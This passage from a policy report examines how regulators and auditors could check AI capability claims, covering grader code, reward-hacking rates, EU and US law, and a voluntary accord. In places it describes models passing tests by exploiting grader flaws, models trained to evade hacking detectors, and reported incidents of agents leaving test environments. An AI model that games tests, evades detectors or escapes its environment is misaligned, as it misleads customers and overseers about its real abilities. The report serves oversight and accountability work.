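Extending this to hacking rates looks easier. An enclave could run the reviewer's detector on the developer's transcripts and release only the number of flagged passes. The developer would not learn how the detector works, so training a model to evade it would be harder. But people would still have to audit the detector, and the developer could leave out unfavorable transcripts unless it had committed to the full set as the model produced them.

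Graders written as ordinary code could also run in an enclave during training and sign a record of every reward. The signed records would show which version of a grader produced each reward, but not that the training software used those rewards.

Proving the training itself is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a prototype proof of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its main calculations took about 131 seconds for a single 512-token sample at the largest size. The attempts in one training step for MiMo-V2.6 total at least 2.5 billion tokens. Even if FlashProve could handle such long attempts at its current speed, proving that the model wrote them would take almost nine months on one graphics processor. That estimate excludes proving the rewards and the updates to the weights.

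## What laws and public commitments require

A developer can refuse to use an enclave or admit an evaluator unless a law requires disclosure. Most of the relevant laws and bills concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They deal only incidentally with whether a reported gain in capability is real.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires documentation for general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots and coding tools. The requirements have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market.

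The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024), which lists what the documentation must contain, comes closer than any of the US texts to requiring a reward specification. It requires a description of the training process, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", which should mean the reward for a model trained by reinforcement learning. But the developer has to provide only a description, not the code, and only in as much detail as suits the model's size and risk. The developer of the `median` grader could truthfully answer that training rewards code that passes unit tests, and the regulator would not learn about the flaw.

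A second part of the annex applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must describe how they evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and results, and how they identify limitations. A developer could report reward hacking as a limitation of a test, but the annex does not mention hacking rates or held-out tests.

According to the European Commission, developers provide this documentation on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build products on a model receive information about its capabilities and limits. The public receives only a summary of the training content.

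Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the code's transparency chapter, leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to the safety and security chapter. That chapter is more specific about tests than the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, usually by the time they release the model. The report explains which tasks the tests used, how the developer scored them and how the developer got the best performance out of the model. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

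Five samples are too few to check for reward hacking. In the invented example, the new model used an exploit to pass 12 of its 100 problems, so five random transcripts would have about a 48% chance of including at least one that shows the exploit. Thirty almost certainly would, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. But this part of the code covers only tests of systemic risks such as cyberattacks, so a developer would not have to send samples from an ordinary coding benchmark.

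Signatories also agree to let independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues propose access levels that try to define what "appropriate" access means under the code.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For general-purpose models, it can request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

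Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the two powers most useful for checking a claim. Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to demonstrate compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model and request access to it through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". It is unclear whether this access would include a training grader, which shapes the model but is not part of it.

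The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, covered those summaries and copyright. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that the 30 or more companies were answering questions about safety and security. It reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing their replies, and noted that a request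 does not establish a violation.

On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents left their test environments, a European Commission spokesman said that the Commission could evaluate models and in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall them. This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' reports, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

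Those environments could eventually matter more for capability claims than the documentation does, because the Commission could use them with its own tasks and a stricter grader to produce a held-out result without seeing the developer's graders. However, Article 92 allows evaluations only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, not to test whether a model is as good at data analysis as its developer claims.

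### State laws in the US

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The law defines frontier models by the computation used in training. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions.

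A summary that meets SB 53's requirements may leave out most of what an outsider would need to repeat the test. The law does not require developers to disclose the number of test items, the grader or the transcripts, or to get an outside audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, which has no such requirement.

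Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed the bill as awaiting signature in June 2026 and treated all three state measures as part of one emerging framework. An annual audit could let an outsider see test records that a public summary omits, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed its safety plan has little reason to examine an ordinary benchmark score.

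Two other California bills concern who does the checking. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. A register could make it easier to find a qualified reviewer, but it would not specify what the developer should show that reviewer.

The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws. A Justice Department task force is assigned to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement declaring that some of them conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these moves is a statute.

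### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill goes further than SB 53, especially on audits. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), members introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three main duties:

| Duty | Who has to comply | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
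| A transparency report with every new frontier model, including each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results | Any developer of a frontier model | The public |
| A yearly audit of whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The public and federal officials, with redactions |
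| An assessment, at least every six months, of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The Commerce Department and the developer |

None of these provisions mentions grader code, hacking rates or held-out results. Auditors would have the best chance of obtaining them, because they would get access to all materials, records, personnel and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. If a developer's safety framework relied on a cybersecurity test, the auditor could plausibly ask for the test's grader and transcripts. A request for the graders used to train the model's general coding ability would be harder to justify.

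The bill's terms for auditors address several problems that METR and others have had. A developer could require an auditor to read material on its premises and could forbid note-taking, but it could not make payment depend on the findings. The body carrying out the six-monthly assessment would have to describe any material limits on its access. A developer that redacted a public report would have to justify the redaction and send the unredacted copy to the Commerce Department. At least one official could then judge whether the redaction was warranted, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage reports.

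The transparency report must also be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", which sounds broader than the duty is. A program could collect and compare the published results from many reports, but those results would not show whether a model passed a test by exploiting a flaw in it.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its current form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, is reworking it and may go ahead without him. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

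That addition could directly cover one kind of capability claim. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up its research, and such an audit would examine that sort of evidence.

Trahan released an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, another Democrat, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Anthropic has circulated a draft that would require public reports on new models and regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It is also limited to serious risks. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. There was still no comprehensive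 federal law on 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of control:

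- Internal controls that monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The word "capabilities" could allow an outside auditor to report a test that accepts exploits, because a company that relies on such a test is not monitoring capabilities as intended. But the report would go to the board committee, and the accord does not commit the company to publishing it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits with very different standards for what counts as a successful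 attempt.

Since the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI have reached agreements with outside evaluators. Both companies had promised this earlier in September, so the agreements are weak evidence that the accord changed their behavior. The signatories also agreed to hold meetings on standards and best practices. Those meetings would be a natural place to define a hacked pass, if the companies wanted a definition.

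### Duties to tell the truth about a score

Some of these texts punish false statements, but within narrow limits. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The FRONTIER Act would ban knowingly false or knowingly misleading statements in a transparency report about any subject the report must cover. The EU can fine a developer for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

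If the 100 problems in the invented example tested whether the model could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to publish the result. The developer might break that law if it knew about the 12 exploited passes and let readers think the model had solved all 80 problems properly. If the problems were ordinary programming tasks, none of the three rules would normally apply to the announcement.

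Regulators who enforce laws on catastrophic risk worry that a developer will make a dangerous model look weaker than it is, whereas customers comparing products worry that a model's score is too high. If a developer counts every test the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the test as a success, the score may therefore look cautious in a risk report but misleading in an advertisement.

General consumer law covers advertising for any product. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under the FTC's published policy, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. EU law on unfair commercial practices also bans misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics.

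In 2025 the FTC applied these rules in a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing. The alleged problem resembles that of a model that does well on familiar tasks and badly on held-out ones. Workado settled, and the order required it to have reliable evidence for future claims about its detectors' accuracy. Because the case settled, no court decided how much evidence a developer needs for a benchmark score.

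To protect investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule about misleading statements, but half-truths can. A developer would therefore not break that part just by never publishing a hacking rate. Its position would be weaker if it told investors about a 15-point gain while knowing that 11 of those points came from exploits.

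An investor would also have to prove that the omission was important and that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. This could favour a developer that never looked for exploits over one that did. The FTC's requirement of a reasonable basis, however, does not depend on intent, and a company that never checked how its model passed may struggle to meet it.

Under both bodies of law, investigators can demand a developer's graders and transcripts once someone suspects a problem, but the developer doesn't have to publish them in advance. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave these generally applicable laws in place.

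### Which disclosures each instrument reaches

| Instrument | Grader code | Test details | Hacking rates | Held-out results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | A description of what training optimises for, to regulators on request; access to the code is uncertain | Methods, scoring and samples for tests of systemic risk, to the AI Office | Not named, but samples may reveal exploits | Not named, but the Commission can run its own tests |
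| SB 53 (in force) | Not named | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, to the public | Not named | Not named |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Auditors only, if reasonably necessary | Catastrophic-risk results to the public, and more to auditors | Auditors only, if reasonably necessary | Auditors only, if reasonably necessary |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Depends on the auditor's agreement | Depends on the auditor's agreement | Not named | Not named |
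| US consumer and securities law (in force) | Investigators can demand it | Investigators can demand them | An omission may be misleading | An omission may be misleading |
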